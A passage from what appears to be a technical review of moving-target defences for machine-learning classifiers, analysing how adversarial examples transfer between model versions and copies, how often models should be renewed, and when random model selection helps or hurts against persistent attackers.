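| EI-MTD, Qian and colleagues | Small edge devices | Fixed pool of students trained by a cloud model | One model, chosen by a game | Never | Some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs |
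| StratDef, Rashid and Such | Android and Windows malware | Fixed pool selected for the expected attacker | One model, chosen at random, by a game or by a ranking | Never | Accuracy up by more than 50% in the hardest conditions |
| HybridMTD, Tahayori and colleagues | Images, text, network data and heart signals | Fixed pool of ten networks | Majority of four drawn at random | Never | 85–99% accuracy under attack on digits, 21–65% on Twitter messages |

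## Does an attack built on one model still work on another version or another device?

Every moving-target defence relies on adversarial examples built on one model failing against another. How often they fail depends on the attack as much as on the models. Attacks that stop as soon as they fool the attacker's own model can have transfer rates of around 7%, while attacks designed to transfer can exceed 80%, even between networks with different architectures.

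### Why attacks carry over

A white-box attacker changes an image in the direction that raises the error of a model they hold. Whether the same change harms a second model depends on how closely the two models' gradients agree. Write *g*₁ for the gradient of the attacker's model at some photograph, and *g*₂ for the gradient of the victim's. If the attacker makes a small change of size *ε* along *g*₁, the victim's error rises by about

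*ε* · ‖*g*₂‖ · cos *θ*,

where ‖*g*₂‖ is the length of the victim's gradient and *θ* is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large almost always have a cosine close to 0.

Real networks can have similar gradients even when they are trained from different random seeds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, compared two networks that had the same architecture and training data but different seeds. Across 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average cosine similarity between their gradients was quite high. It also varied widely between images, so an attacker who can choose the image may find one for which the two gradients point in similar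 directions.

Both networks learn from the same photographs, so they tend to pick up the same cues, and their shared architecture processes those cues in similar ways. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore expect attacks to carry over more easily between copies of one product than between unrelated models.

### Measuring the transfer rate

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, calculate the transfer rate as

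(1/|*A*|) · Σ 1[*f*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ) ≠ *y*ᵢ],

where *A* is the set of examples, *f* is the victim, and the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This counts every wrong answer, including those the victim would have given without an attack. In their benchmark, one adversarially trained network misclassified close to 40% of the images under most of the attacks, weak or strong, so many of those errors were probably ordinary mistakes. The denominator matters too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count only the examples that misled the attacker's own copy, which separates a failure to transfer from an attack that never worked.

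For DeepMTD, Song and colleagues trained a new model from scratch for each of three image collections, using the base model's architecture. They tested the new models on adversarial examples that had all misled the base model. The new models misclassified 6.72% of these examples on MNIST digits, 17.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7.17% on German road signs. The CIFAR-10 figure may include ordinary mistakes, which are common on that collection.

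One parameter of the Carlini–Wagner attack, *κ*, explains much of this. It sets how far the wrong label's score must exceed every other score for the attack to succeed. Song and colleagues used *κ* = 0, which moves the picture barely across the base model's decision boundary. The new model's boundary is in a slightly different place, so it still classifies many of these pictures correctly. A higher *κ* pushes the picture further across but requires a larger change. On digits, the change was plainly visible at *κ* = 45 and could erase the digit at *κ* = 95. On CIFAR-10, the transfer rate rose with the size of the change.

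Song and colleagues chose *κ* = 0 to make the attack hard for people to notice. That makes sense for an attack that alters pixels, but an attacker who puts stickers on a road sign has already accepted a visible change and has little reason to stop at the model's decision boundary.

### Attacks designed to transfer

Wang and colleagues collected more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under the same conditions. The attacker has ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and may change each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255. The targets are other networks, which the attacker cannot query. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs that each network misclassified. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers, a newer family with a very different structure.

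| Attack built on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large step (FGSM) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Many small steps (I-FGSM) | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Small steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Momentum and nearby gradients (VMI-FGSM) | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 |
| Gradient relevance attack (GRA) | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 |

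Taking many small steps makes the attack almost perfect against ResNet-50 but less effective than a single crude step against the other networks, because the search fits the peculiarities of one model. The better attacks avoid this by smoothing out directions that matter only to the attacker's model. Momentum carries part of each step's direction into the next, and VMI-FGSM also uses the gradients at slightly altered versions of the picture.

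Attacks also carry over from transformers to convolutional networks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports an attack built on a vision transformer that misled six convolutional networks 84.3% of the time on average. Against five defences, it still succeeded 70.8% of the time.

How well an attack transfers also depends on the surrogate used to build it. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared surrogates with 36 architectures and found that attacks built on adversarially trained models consistently transferred better. This could be a problem for designs such as Morphence, which adversarially train part of their model pool. Adversarial training makes a model harder to mislead, but an attacker who has a copy of that model may have the best available surrogate for attacking its successors.

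These rates aren't directly comparable with DeepMTD's, because the images, networks and permitted changes are all larger. But the attackers in the newer studies also had a harder task, because the target models had different architectures from their own. DeepMTD's figures of 7% to 17% therefore apply to an attacker who makes the smallest possible change, and are far too low as a general estimate.

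One objection to the high figures is that they are averages. According to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), Katzir and Elovici showed in 2021 that an attacker can hardly ever predict whether a particular example will transfer to an unseen model. That would deter someone who gets one attempt and faces serious consequences for failure, such as a person trying to fool a face-recognition lock. It matters less to someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, because thousands of cars pass and only some need to misread it.

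### What retraining achieved for Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* shows how an attacker can recover from a change of model in a real product. Gmail uses a classifier called Magika to identify an attachment's file type, which helps decide which malware scanner examines it. Google had published the model and was running the same weights in Gmail, so anyone could build a white-box attack. The paper tests what Google would gain by keeping a different version private.

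With 10 altered bytes, the white-box attack succeeded about 90% of the time. Against a version retrained from a different random seed, the same kind of attack succeeded 35% of the time. But an attacker can also retrain the model. To test this, the researchers trained extra versions and searched for changes that misled all of them at once. Even one extra version helped noticeably, and with many versions, the success rate approached that of the white-box attack. A change that misleads many versions relies on something they share, which a new version probably shares too.

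Other variations also gave way. A private model with a different architecture was harder to attack but not safe. Secretly changing which parts of the file the model reads worked well until the attacker trained up to 4,096 variants, after which the success rate passed 90%. The researchers also tried to separate the gradients directly, by fine-tuning the public model with the loss

*L* = *L*(classification) + *λ* · cos(*g*(public), *g*(private)),

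where *λ* sets how heavily training penalises similar gradients. This reduced transfer at first, but an attacker who trained surrogates with the same penalty regained much of the loss.

The most resistant version used a secret key to scramble each 16-byte block of a file with one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally applies at least ten. The private model learned to classify the scrambled data. An attacker with 512 surrogate models, each trained with its own key, had to alter 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has since deployed the defence.

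The keyed scrambling used in Gmail may not suit a car camera. The researchers suspect that it works because file types differ so much that a classifier can still tell them apart after scrambling, and they are unsure whether it would work for subtler tasks. Gmail also keeps its key on Google's servers, while a car would have to store the key on board, where the owner could look for it. Giving every car its own key would at least stop a key extracted from one car from exposing the others.

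### A different copy for every owner

When all cars run the same model, an attack that works on one works on all of them, so the transfer rate is 100%. To lower it, Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that the seller give each buyer a different copy of the model. They assume that attackers can query their own copies but can't read the weights, because secure hardware hides them. The extraction studies found that phone apps seldom have such protection.

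The obvious way to make copies is to train each one separately. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained ten networks for each of two image collections and tested the attacks on all 90 pairings of attacker and victim. They also tried two cheaper methods, which modify one trained network using a secret random seed for each buyer:

- The permutation method pairs each class with a secret partner and adds part of the partner's score to its own. To change the answer, an attack has to overcome both scores, and the pairs differ between copies.
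- The attractor method adds a second component to the network, so that copy *i* outputs *M*(*x*) + *R*ᵢ(*x*), rescaled so that the scores add up to 1. *M* is the original network. *R*ᵢ creates steep bumps and holes in the scores, in places that depend on the seed. An attack on one copy tends to slide into the nearest hole, which is somewhere else in the next copy.

The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on one copy that also worked on another.

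| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10: Boundary | CIFAR-10: HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10: GeoDA | Road signs: Boundary | Road signs: HopSkipJump | Road signs: GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.5 | 5.8 | 27.0 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Permutation | 22.7 | 34.0 | 20.5 | 7.9 | 19.8 | 12.1 |
| Attractors | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Attractors and separate training | 3.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

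The attractor method beat separate training in most of these tests. Each separately trained copy took over an hour of computing and 78 megabytes of storage, while an attractor copy needed no training and only 2 kilobytes. It added 0.4 milliseconds to a classification that took 3.5 milliseconds. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.8% to 95.3% on road signs.

The three attacks in the table are black-box attacks that search for the smallest change that works, so these low rates have the same limitation as DeepMTD's. The attractor method also leaves the same original network intact inside every copy, so an attacker who extracted the model file could presumably remove the added component and attack that network.

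### Attackers who combine several copies

An attacker who buys several copies of a model can look for what they have in common. Zhang, Xu and colleagues built such an attack, making the pessimistic assumption that the attacker has reconstructed the weights. The attack averages the outputs of all the copies, so that each copy's irregularities partly cancel, and then searches for the nearest decision boundary of the average. It keeps only the examples that mislead every copy the attacker holds. With attractor copies, the attack's success against a new victim grew in proportion to the number of copies the attacker held.

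Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, model the problem with random numbers. For a given attack, *O* is its effect on the shared original network and *R*ᵢ is its effect on the part unique to copy *i*. The total effect on copy *i* is

*C*ᵢ = *ηO* + (1 − *η*)*R*ᵢ,

where *η* is the weight of the shared part, and the attack succeeds if *C*ᵢ exceeds a threshold *t*. An attacker with *n* copies keeps only attacks for which *C*₁ to *C*ₙ all exceed *t*. Attacks that pass this filter tend to have a large *O*, and a large *O* also works on the victim.

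Zhang, Fang and Chang changed the method so that the strength of the added component varies with the input. The component is strong near the decision boundary, which attacks have to cross, and far from it, where the original network is too confident for the addition to change the answer. It is weak in between. With this change, the success rate of the combined attack on CIFAR-10 levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 copies. The success rate of a version of the boundary attack rose slowly, and the researchers could not tell whether it would level off because they tested only ten copies.

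The researchers' own formula is a reason for caution about the 15%. If *O* and *R*ᵢ follow normal distributions, as the researchers assume, requiring an attack to work on more copies selects for larger values of *O*, and the chance of success on the victim approaches 100%. The attacker is limited because suitable attacks become very rare. In the simulation, the researchers struggled to find any that worked on more than 17 copies.

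The price of a copy also affects how many versions of a model an attacker can collect. An app maker who gives each account a different version should expect attackers to collect them, because opening forty accounts on a phone app may cost nothing, while buying forty cars is expensive.

### VeilNN

VeilNN is a recent attempt to give each user of an app a different version of the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, assume that the attacker can unpack the app and read the model, which is more realistic for phones than assuming black-box access.

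When a user downloads the app, VeilNN makes a new copy of the model. It inserts groups of extra neurons whose contributions cancel before they reach the next layer, adds pairs of layers that undo each other, splits some layers into parallel branches and merges others. These changes hide the model's structure but are meant to leave its outputs unchanged. They can't stop an adversarial example from transferring between copies, because two models that always give the same answers fail on the same inputs.

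The protection therefore has to come from a further step, which changes the weights. VeilNN factorises a weight matrix as

*W* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ,

where *U* and *V* hold directions and Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each direction. Each user's copy keeps *U* and *V* but gets its own small random changes to the singular values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues then give a bound on the chance that an attack built on copy 1 succeeds against copy 2:

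*P*(success) ≤ *k* · cos *θ*, with cos *θ* = tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / √(tr(Σ₁²) · tr(Σ₂²)).

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, *θ* is meant to be the angle between the best attack directions for the two copies, and *k* is a constant that depends on the task.

The bound offers little reassurance. If no singular value changes by more than a fraction *r*, the cosine is at least (1 − *r*²)/(1 + *r*²). For changes of up to 10%, that is 0.98, so the bound is close to *k*, and the paper does not derive a value for *k*. The formula also compares the two lists of singular values, not the attack directions. Both copies share *V*, and the direction that a single matrix stretches most is a column of *V*, so in this simplified setting the best attack direction usually stays the same.

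The case for VeilNN thus rests on its experiments. At the recommended strengths, attacks built on one user's copy failed on other copies 49.19% of the time, averaged over five attacks. The average for each attack ranged from 43.74% for projected gradient descent to 57.71% for the fast gradient sign method, and the highest single failure rate was 81.19%. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by about 3% on average. VeilNN is a real improvement on identical copies, but about half of the attacks still worked on other copies.

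Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested existing defences against the same threat, and only retraining the model for each device gave substantial protection. Retraining stopped 44.29% of attacks, falling to 29.83% as the attacks grew stronger, while VeilNN stopped 56.92%, falling to 35.29%. Adversarial training stopped none, because every device ran the same hardened model and the attacker had a copy of it. A network with random layers stopped at most 5.19%, and about 1% when the attacker could try five times.

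Retraining looks much weaker in VeilNN's tests than in those by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, where only 5% to 27% of attacks carried over between separately trained networks. Different attack methods probably explain much of the gap. VeilNN's attackers could read the weights of their own copy and make larger changes to the inputs, whereas the earlier attackers saw only the model's answers and kept their changes as small as possible.

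VeilNN also depends on keeping the original model secret. Attacks built on the original succeeded against users' copies 80.03% of the time, compared with 45.51% for attacks built on one user's copy. If the maker shipped the original to everybody before adopting VeilNN, attackers may already have it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues recognise that someone could reconstruct the original by comparing many copies, and they rearrange the layers partly to prevent this. The rearrangement should hinder an attacker who averages the copies' weights, but it would not hinder one who averages their outputs, as in the attack on attractor copies.

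### What an ordinary maintenance update changes

Makers mostly update models to improve accuracy or speed, and the new model tends to stay close to the old one. Fine-tuning continues training the existing weights on new data. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the maker trains while leaving the original weights unchanged.

*TRAP* (2026) tests whether an attack built on a fine-tuned model also works on the original model. The attack uses a printed patch to mislead robots whose models turn camera images and instructions into actions. A patch built for a fine-tuned version of MolmoAct, one such model, succeeded 48.05% of the time against that version and 18.39% of the time against the original, so it kept over a third of its success rate without any adjustment. For another model, InstructVLA, success fell from 33.10% to 9.20% when the patch was used against a variant that also receives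 data about the robot's position and state. The attack was not designed to transfer between models.

Other evidence is less favourable to the defender. The models in a Morphence pool all start from one base model, and 86% of the fast-gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 carried over between them, even though Amich and Eshete took steps to make them differ. Successive fine-tuned releases of a product are related in much the same way, and their makers usually take no such steps.

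Quantization alone probably achieves even less, since it only stores the same weights less precisely. Zhou and colleagues built their white-box attacks on converted copies of phone models, some in a different number format, and the attacks still worked on the originals. An adapter could in principle move the decision boundaries a long way, but a maker who trains it to improve accuracy on new road signs has no reason to expect it to change how the model fails on the old ones. A maker who wants an update to serve as a defence should measure, before release, how often attacks built on the old version and designed to transfer still work on the new one.

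### Updates that create new weaknesses

An update can also make the model vulnerable on images where the old version withstood attack. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call it a robustness negative flip when an attack finds no change to an image, within a fixed limit, that misleads the old model but finds one that misleads the new model. The attacker builds a new attack for each model, so a flip doesn't show that an attack transfers between them.

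The team took seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers, all designed to resist attacks, and simulated replacing each with each of the others. Even when the new model was more robust overall, about 2% to 6% of the test images became vulnerable. In one replacement, the share of images that an attack could turn into errors fell only from 41.55% to 40.65%, because about 7.2% of the images became safe while 6.30% became vulnerable. An update that improves average robustness could therefore still expose images that matter for safety, such as stop signs.

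An earlier remedy for ordinary accuracy trains the new model to imitate the old one on inputs that the old one classified correctly. Applied to robust models, it did great damage. In the worst case, the share of images open to attack rose from 44.05% to 84.05%. Angioni and colleagues' alternative, robustness-congruent training, starts from the more robust new model and fine-tunes it on adversarial examples with the loss

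(1 − *α* − *β*) · *L* + *α* · *D*(new) + *β* · *D*(old).

*L* is the usual classification error. *D*(new) measures how much the outputs differ from those of the new model before fine-tuning. *D*(old) measures how much they differ from the old model's outputs, and applies only to adversarial examples that the old model classified correctly. The weights *α* and *β* balance these terms.

Across the ten replacements with the most new weaknesses, the average share of newly vulnerable images fell only slightly, from 4.93% to 4.75%, and the share rose in three of the ten. Ordinary accuracy improved by 1.62 points, but overall robustness fell by 0.29 points.

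A new model can in principle be trained to agree with the old one and still serve a moving-target defence, because robustness negative flips concern which images an attacker can exploit, while transfer concerns which alterations work. A new classifier could be vulnerable on the same stop signs as the old one but require different stickers. It is uncertain whether robustness-congruent training produces such models, since imitating the old model's outputs may also make the two models' gradients more similar. A maker who uses it in a moving-target defence would have to check both the newly vulnerable images and the transfer rate.

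## How often, and how unpredictably, should the model change?

A maker should replace the model before an attacker has time to copy it and build a working attack. Replacing it much more often than that gains little, because some old attacks still work on each new model. The value of unpredictability is harder to judge, because choosing models at random can make each attempt less likely to succeed but can also give a persistent attacker more chances.

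### A race between maker and attacker

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, makes the race concrete. Suppose an attacker starts work as soon as a new model arrives and needs *a* days to copy it and build an attack. The maker replaces the model every *T* days. An attack built for the current model succeeds with probability *s*, and one built for an older model succeeds with probability *t*, the transfer rate. If *a* is less than *T*, the attacker's long-run success rate is

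*s*(1 − *a*/*T*) + *t*(*a*/*T*).

If *a* is at least *T*, each attack is out of date by the time it is ready, and the success rate is *t*.

If *a* = 10 days, *s* = 1 and *t* = 0.07 (roughly the transfer rate for road signs in the DeepMTD experiments), the attacker succeeds about 69% of the time when the model is replaced every 30 days. Replacing it every 7 days lowers the success rate to 7%, and even hourly replacement would not lower it further.

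That sharp drop depends on the attacker always needing exactly ten days. Jones, Outkin and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD*, treat an attack as a series of attempts that each have the same chance of working, so some attacks take much less time than others. If the average is *m* days, the attacker has an up-to-date attack for a fraction

1 − (*m*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*m*))

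of the time. The table compares the two assumptions, and adds a column for attacks designed to transfer.

| Renewal period | Always 10 days, *t* = 0.07 | 10 days on average, *t* = 0.07 | Always 10 days, *t* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 85% | 85% | 97% |
| 30 days | 69% | 71% | 93% |
| 15 days | 38% | 52% | 87% |
| 7 days | 7% | 33% | 80% |
| 1 day | 7% | 11% | 80% |

Renewing the model achieves little if the attacker works much faster. Shortening the renewal period from 60 days to 30 doubles the maker's work, but the attacker still succeeds more than two thirds of the time. The success rate can't fall below *t*, however short the period, so if attacks transfer 80% of the time, making the models more different would help more than replacing them more often.

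Both *a* and *t* can change in the attacker's favour. Software that automates extraction shortens *a*, perhaps to hours if the target is a phone app and the attack needs no physical work. If *a* is one day, the attacker's success rate under monthly renewal is 97%. An attacker who collects retired models can also raise *t* by building attacks that mislead all of them, as the Gmail researchers did.

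### Paying for each move

The timing model ignores the cost of renewal. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for a resource, such as a password or a server. Either can take it at any moment by paying a fixed cost, and keeps it until the other moves. Neither can see who holds it without moving. A player's benefit is the share of time they hold the resource, minus their spending on moves per unit of time. For a deployed model, the resource is up-to-date knowledge of the model, which the attacker takes by extracting the current version and the maker takes back by replacing it.

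Suppose both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point, and the defender moves at least as often as the attacker. If the defender makes *α*₀ moves per day and the attacker makes *α*₁, the attacker moves in a fraction *α*₁/*α*₀ of the defender's intervals and holds the resource for, on average, half of each of those intervals. The attacker therefore holds the resource for a fraction *α*₁/(2*α*₀) of the time.

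The defender can make attacks unprofitable by renewing the model often enough. If each attack costs as much as ten days of control is worth, intervals shorter than 20 days leave an attacker who cannot see the renewals with less than ten days of control per attack, on average. An attacker who can see each renewal would strike immediately afterwards and keep control for nearly the whole interval, so the defender would need intervals shorter than ten days.

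The players' relative costs also determine how long each has control. Van Dijk and colleagues calculate the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If a move costs the defender *k*₀ and the attacker *k*₁, with *k*₀ smaller, the attacker has control for a fraction *k*₀/(2*k*₁) of the time, and the cost of their moves cancels out their gains. With equal costs, each player has control half the time. If renewal costs a tenth as much as an attack, the attacker's share is 5%. A maker may therefore gain more from reducing the cost of renewal than from perfecting its schedule.

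In FlipIt, a player who loses the resource loses all of it. An attacker on a classifier keeps their old attacks, which still succeed at rate *t* after an update without further work. If *t* is 0.8, building a new attack raises the success rate by at most 0.2, so a fairly slow update schedule could make new attacks not worth building. The attacker would then have dropped out of the game as FlipIt defines it, but 80% of their existing stickers would still work.

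### Regular or random intervals?

The best schedule depends on what the attacker can observe. If the attacker gets no feedback, regular intervals are best. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that a regular schedule with a random starting point beats all others with the same average rate, provided that both sides use intervals that are either fixed or drawn independently from a single continuous distribution.

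For the same average interval between moves, an irregular schedule lets an attacker who strikes at a random moment keep control for longer on average than a regular one does. Irregular schedules contain some long intervals, and the attacker is more likely to strike during one of these. If the defender moves every 30 days, the attacker keeps control for 15 days on average. If the intervals follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days, the attacker keeps control for 30 days on average.

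The advantage reverses if the attacker learns, with each move, exactly when the defender last moved. The attacker can then work out the interval of a regular schedule and strike just after each renewal. Exponential intervals make this information useless, because the chance of a renewal tomorrow is the same however long ago the last one was. According to van Dijk and colleagues, the attacker's best reply to such a schedule is to ignore the information and move at regular intervals. In their experiments, the defender did better still by adding a fixed wait before each random one. They leave open which schedule is best against this attacker.

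Deployed models fit neither case well, because anyone who owns the same type of car can see when a new model arrives, and building an attack takes time. *FlipThem*, which extends the game to several resources, mentions a version by Laszka and colleagues in which the defender's moves are visible and attacks take time.

Under the timing model, random intervals are a mistake here. With *a* fixed at ten days, a regular seven-day schedule always retires the model before an attack is ready. Exponentially distributed intervals averaging seven days leave a model more than ten days old in use for e^(−10/7), or 24%, of the time. No irregular schedule with the same average does better than the regular one, because a long interval can give the attacker an opening that shorter intervals elsewhere don't offset. The maker should therefore keep the timing regular and make the new weights unpredictable. Random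 timing may still be useful when an attacker can discover a renewal only by trying an attack.

### When is changing the model worth its cost?

Jones and colleagues extended FlipIt to answer this question. In their game, PLADD (Probabilistic Learning Attacker, Dynamic Defender), attacks take a random time to succeed, and the attacker becomes faster after the first success. The defender can "take", which removes the attacker's control but not their knowledge, or "morph", which also cancels any attack in progress and returns the attacker to their original speed. For the road-sign classifier, a take would be cleaning stickers off the signs, and a morph would be installing a new model.

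If the defender uses only takes, one every *τ* days, and attacks take *m* days on average, the attacker's benefit per day is

1 − (*α* + *m*(1 + *β*)) · (1 − e^(−*τ*/*m*))/*τ*,

where *α* is the cost of starting an attack and *β* is the cost of each day spent on it. With *m* = 10, *α* = 5 and *β* = 0, the attacker breaks even when *τ* is about 8.7 days. More frequent takes make the attack unprofitable. Jones and colleagues prove that some break-even interval exists for any continuous distribution of attack times with a finite average.

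They then looked for the cheapest regular schedule that makes attacks unprofitable, with and without morphs. Across much of the range they plotted, morphs did not lower the defender's costs. Morphs were valuable when they cost little more than takes and slowed the attacker a lot. The best policy tended to switch abruptly from using almost no morphs to using one at nearly every move, although the switch was more gradual when attacks were very cheap.

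Jones and colleagues did not calibrate the game against real attacks, so a car maker can't use it to work out which side of the threshold they are on. But the game does show that a car maker needs to measure how much longer an attacker needs after a change of model than after a simple clean-up. An update that changes only the weights may add little time, because the attacker's extraction tools still work.

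### Why a random choice of model can help

The defences discussed so far use the same model throughout each renewal period. A fixed-pool defence can instead pick a model at random for each input. *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical argument for doing this.

One way to model this problem is as a game between an attacker and a defender, who chooses a two-class classifier that labels inputs by the sign of a continuous function. The attacker knows the classifier and the data distribution, and can move every input by up to *ε*. The attacker also incurs a small penalty, based on either the share of inputs changed or the average size of the changes. Under these assumptions, the game has no deterministic Nash equilibrium. The attacker's best reply to a classifier is to move the inputs that lie near its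 decision boundary. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip where those inputs end up, which creates a new boundary for the attacker to exploit.

The proof depends on the penalty. Without it, an attacker might move every input as far as possible towards the boundary, even when this achieved nothing, and leave the defender with no better response. The theorem means that no deterministic classifier is the best choice against every attack, but it does not measure how often a particular classifier fails.

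A second theorem shows that, for any deterministic classifier *h*₁, a device does strictly better in the worst case by choosing randomly between *h*₁ and a second classifier, *h*₂, than by always using *h*₁. *h*₂ is the classifier that does best against the best attack on *h*₁. The measure is the error rate minus the attacker's penalty, which has a weight *λ* between 0 and 1. The probability of picking *h*₁ must be greater than both *λ* and 1 − *λ*. The attacker knows the probabilities but not which classifier will handle a given input, and doesn't randomise. The theorem sets no minimum size for the improvement.

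On CIFAR-10 photographs, Pinot and colleagues used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, 20% of the time. Accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks was 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83% to 80%.

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let the attacker randomise too. They illustrate the benefit with points on a line. Half of all inputs belong to class A and lie at 0. The other half belong to class B and are split evenly between −1 and 1. One classifier assigns everything left of −½ to class B, and the other assigns everything right of ½ to class B. Without an attack, each gets a quarter of the inputs wrong. An attacker who can move every point by up to 1 raises either classifier's error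 to 100%.

Now suppose the device picks one of the two classifiers at random for each input. The attacker can still move all the B points to 0, where both classifiers label them A. But moving an A point left or right causes only one of the classifiers to get it wrong, so the error falls to 75%.

Meunier and colleagues prove that such a game has an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by changing strategy. The proof assumes that the loss lies between zero and a fixed maximum, and takes the higher value wherever it jumps as the input changes. The error rate of an ordinary neural network with two classes meets these conditions. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender chooses from a finite set of classifiers. A defender who has found the best mixture can publish its probabilities without weakening the guarantee, which fits Kerckhoffs's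 principle.

This theorem doesn't guarantee that the best mixture beats the best single classifier. If the classes are far enough apart, a deterministic classifier is optimal. On CIFAR-10, the team's mixtures beat standard adversarial training by only a little over one percentage point, and training two networks took about four times as long as training one in the standard way. The attack in this test was stronger than the one Pinot and colleagues used, with several restarts and two ways of measuring its progress, so their 13-point gain may be partly due to a weaker attack.

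### When mixing makes things worse

Adding a weak model to the mixture can do more harm than good. Suppose a device picks between two models with equal probability. Let *S* be the share of images on which an attacker can mislead either model, but no single change misleads both. On these images the attacker has to guess which model will answer, and succeeds half the time. The mixture's error under attack is then

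(error of model 1 + error of model 2)/2 − *S*/2.

If an attacker can mislead one model on 40% of images and the other on 60%, the average is 50%. The mixture beats the better model only if *S* is more than 20%. If *S* is 10%, the mixture's error is 45%, and the maker would do better to use the first model alone. High transfer rates make the mixture more likely to do worse than the better model, because the attacker has to guess on fewer images.

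Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, prove a similar condition for a different problem, in which people alter their details to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. The decision-maker announces two classifiers and picks one with equal probability for each applicant. This mixture beats the best deterministic classifier if and only if the errors it avoids, compared with using either classifier alone, outweigh the two classifiers' combined shortfall from that best classifier. The theorem assumes that everyone wants the favourable decision, faces the same known costs and maximises their expected gain.

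Mixing can work here even without misleading anyone, because it makes cheating less worthwhile. If a loan is worth £100 to an applicant and satisfying one classifier costs £70, cheating is worthwhile when approval is certain but not when its probability is one half. In tests with decision trees on three sets of financial and housing data, the mixture improved accuracy by up to 8 to 15 percentage points. The gain appeared only at intermediate costs, because hardly anyone tried to cheat when the cost was very high and everyone could satisfy both trees when it was very low. Using more than two trees added little.

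Geary and Gouk also tested a single tree that the decision-maker kept secret. At first it did at least as well as the mixture. But on the card-fraud data, once applicants had pooled about 100 reported decisions, they could identify the tree well enough that it did worse than the mixture. People can gradually learn a fixed secret model by using it, whereas a fresh random choice remains uncertain even to someone who knows the probabilities. However, an attacker with stickers loses less from a failed attempt than a loan applicant does, so the deterrent effect may be weaker on the road.

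### An attacker who keeps trying

All these theorems are about average error, which is the wrong measure if the attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compares the attacker to a child who asks for the same thing until the parents give in.

Suppose a randomised classifier labels a particular altered image correctly with probability *p* and makes a fresh, independent random choice each time. The probability that it is right *N* times in a row is *p*^*N*, so an attacker can raise the chance of an error just by resubmitting the image, without knowing anything about the model or improving the image between attempts. If the classifier instead makes the random choice once and keeps it, it is still right the first time with probability *p*, but its answer never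 changes, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker.

HybridMTD draws a new set of four from its ten networks for every input, so an attacker can retry the same image against different draws. In the earlier example, an altered image succeeded in one draw out of three. After ten attempts with that image, the attacker would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

The argument also applies to successive replacement models. At DeepMTD's transfer rate for road signs, 7.17%, an attacker who tries a sticker on ten independently renewed models has at most a

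1 − (1 − 0.0717)^10 ≈ 52%

chance of at least one success. The figure is a maximum because *p* belongs to a particular image, whereas 7.17% is an average over many. If every sticker had the same 7.17% chance against each new model, the result would be 52%. If 7.17% of stickers misled every model and the rest misled none, repeating the same sticker would leave the chance at 7.17%.

Lucas and colleagues tested repeated attacks on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. They compared it with a version that adds the same noise patterns every time. The random version was less robust against repeated attacks in every setting, including the usual one with 100 noisy copies.

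They also tested whether randomness helps against a white-box attack. With smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust once each vote used about five copies of the image. A defence that adds noise and then nudges the image towards the training data worked almost as well with fixed noise as with random noise.

The results were less clear for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it with an image-generating model. Accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise but only 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and cycling through three matched the random version. The paper's conclusion that removing randomness doesn't reduce robustness fits DiffPure poorly if "deterministic" means one fixed pattern. But an attacker could easily learn a cycle of three patterns, so part of the measured robustness may have arisen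 because the attack didn't account for the cycle. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness hinders black-box attacks that search by querying the model.

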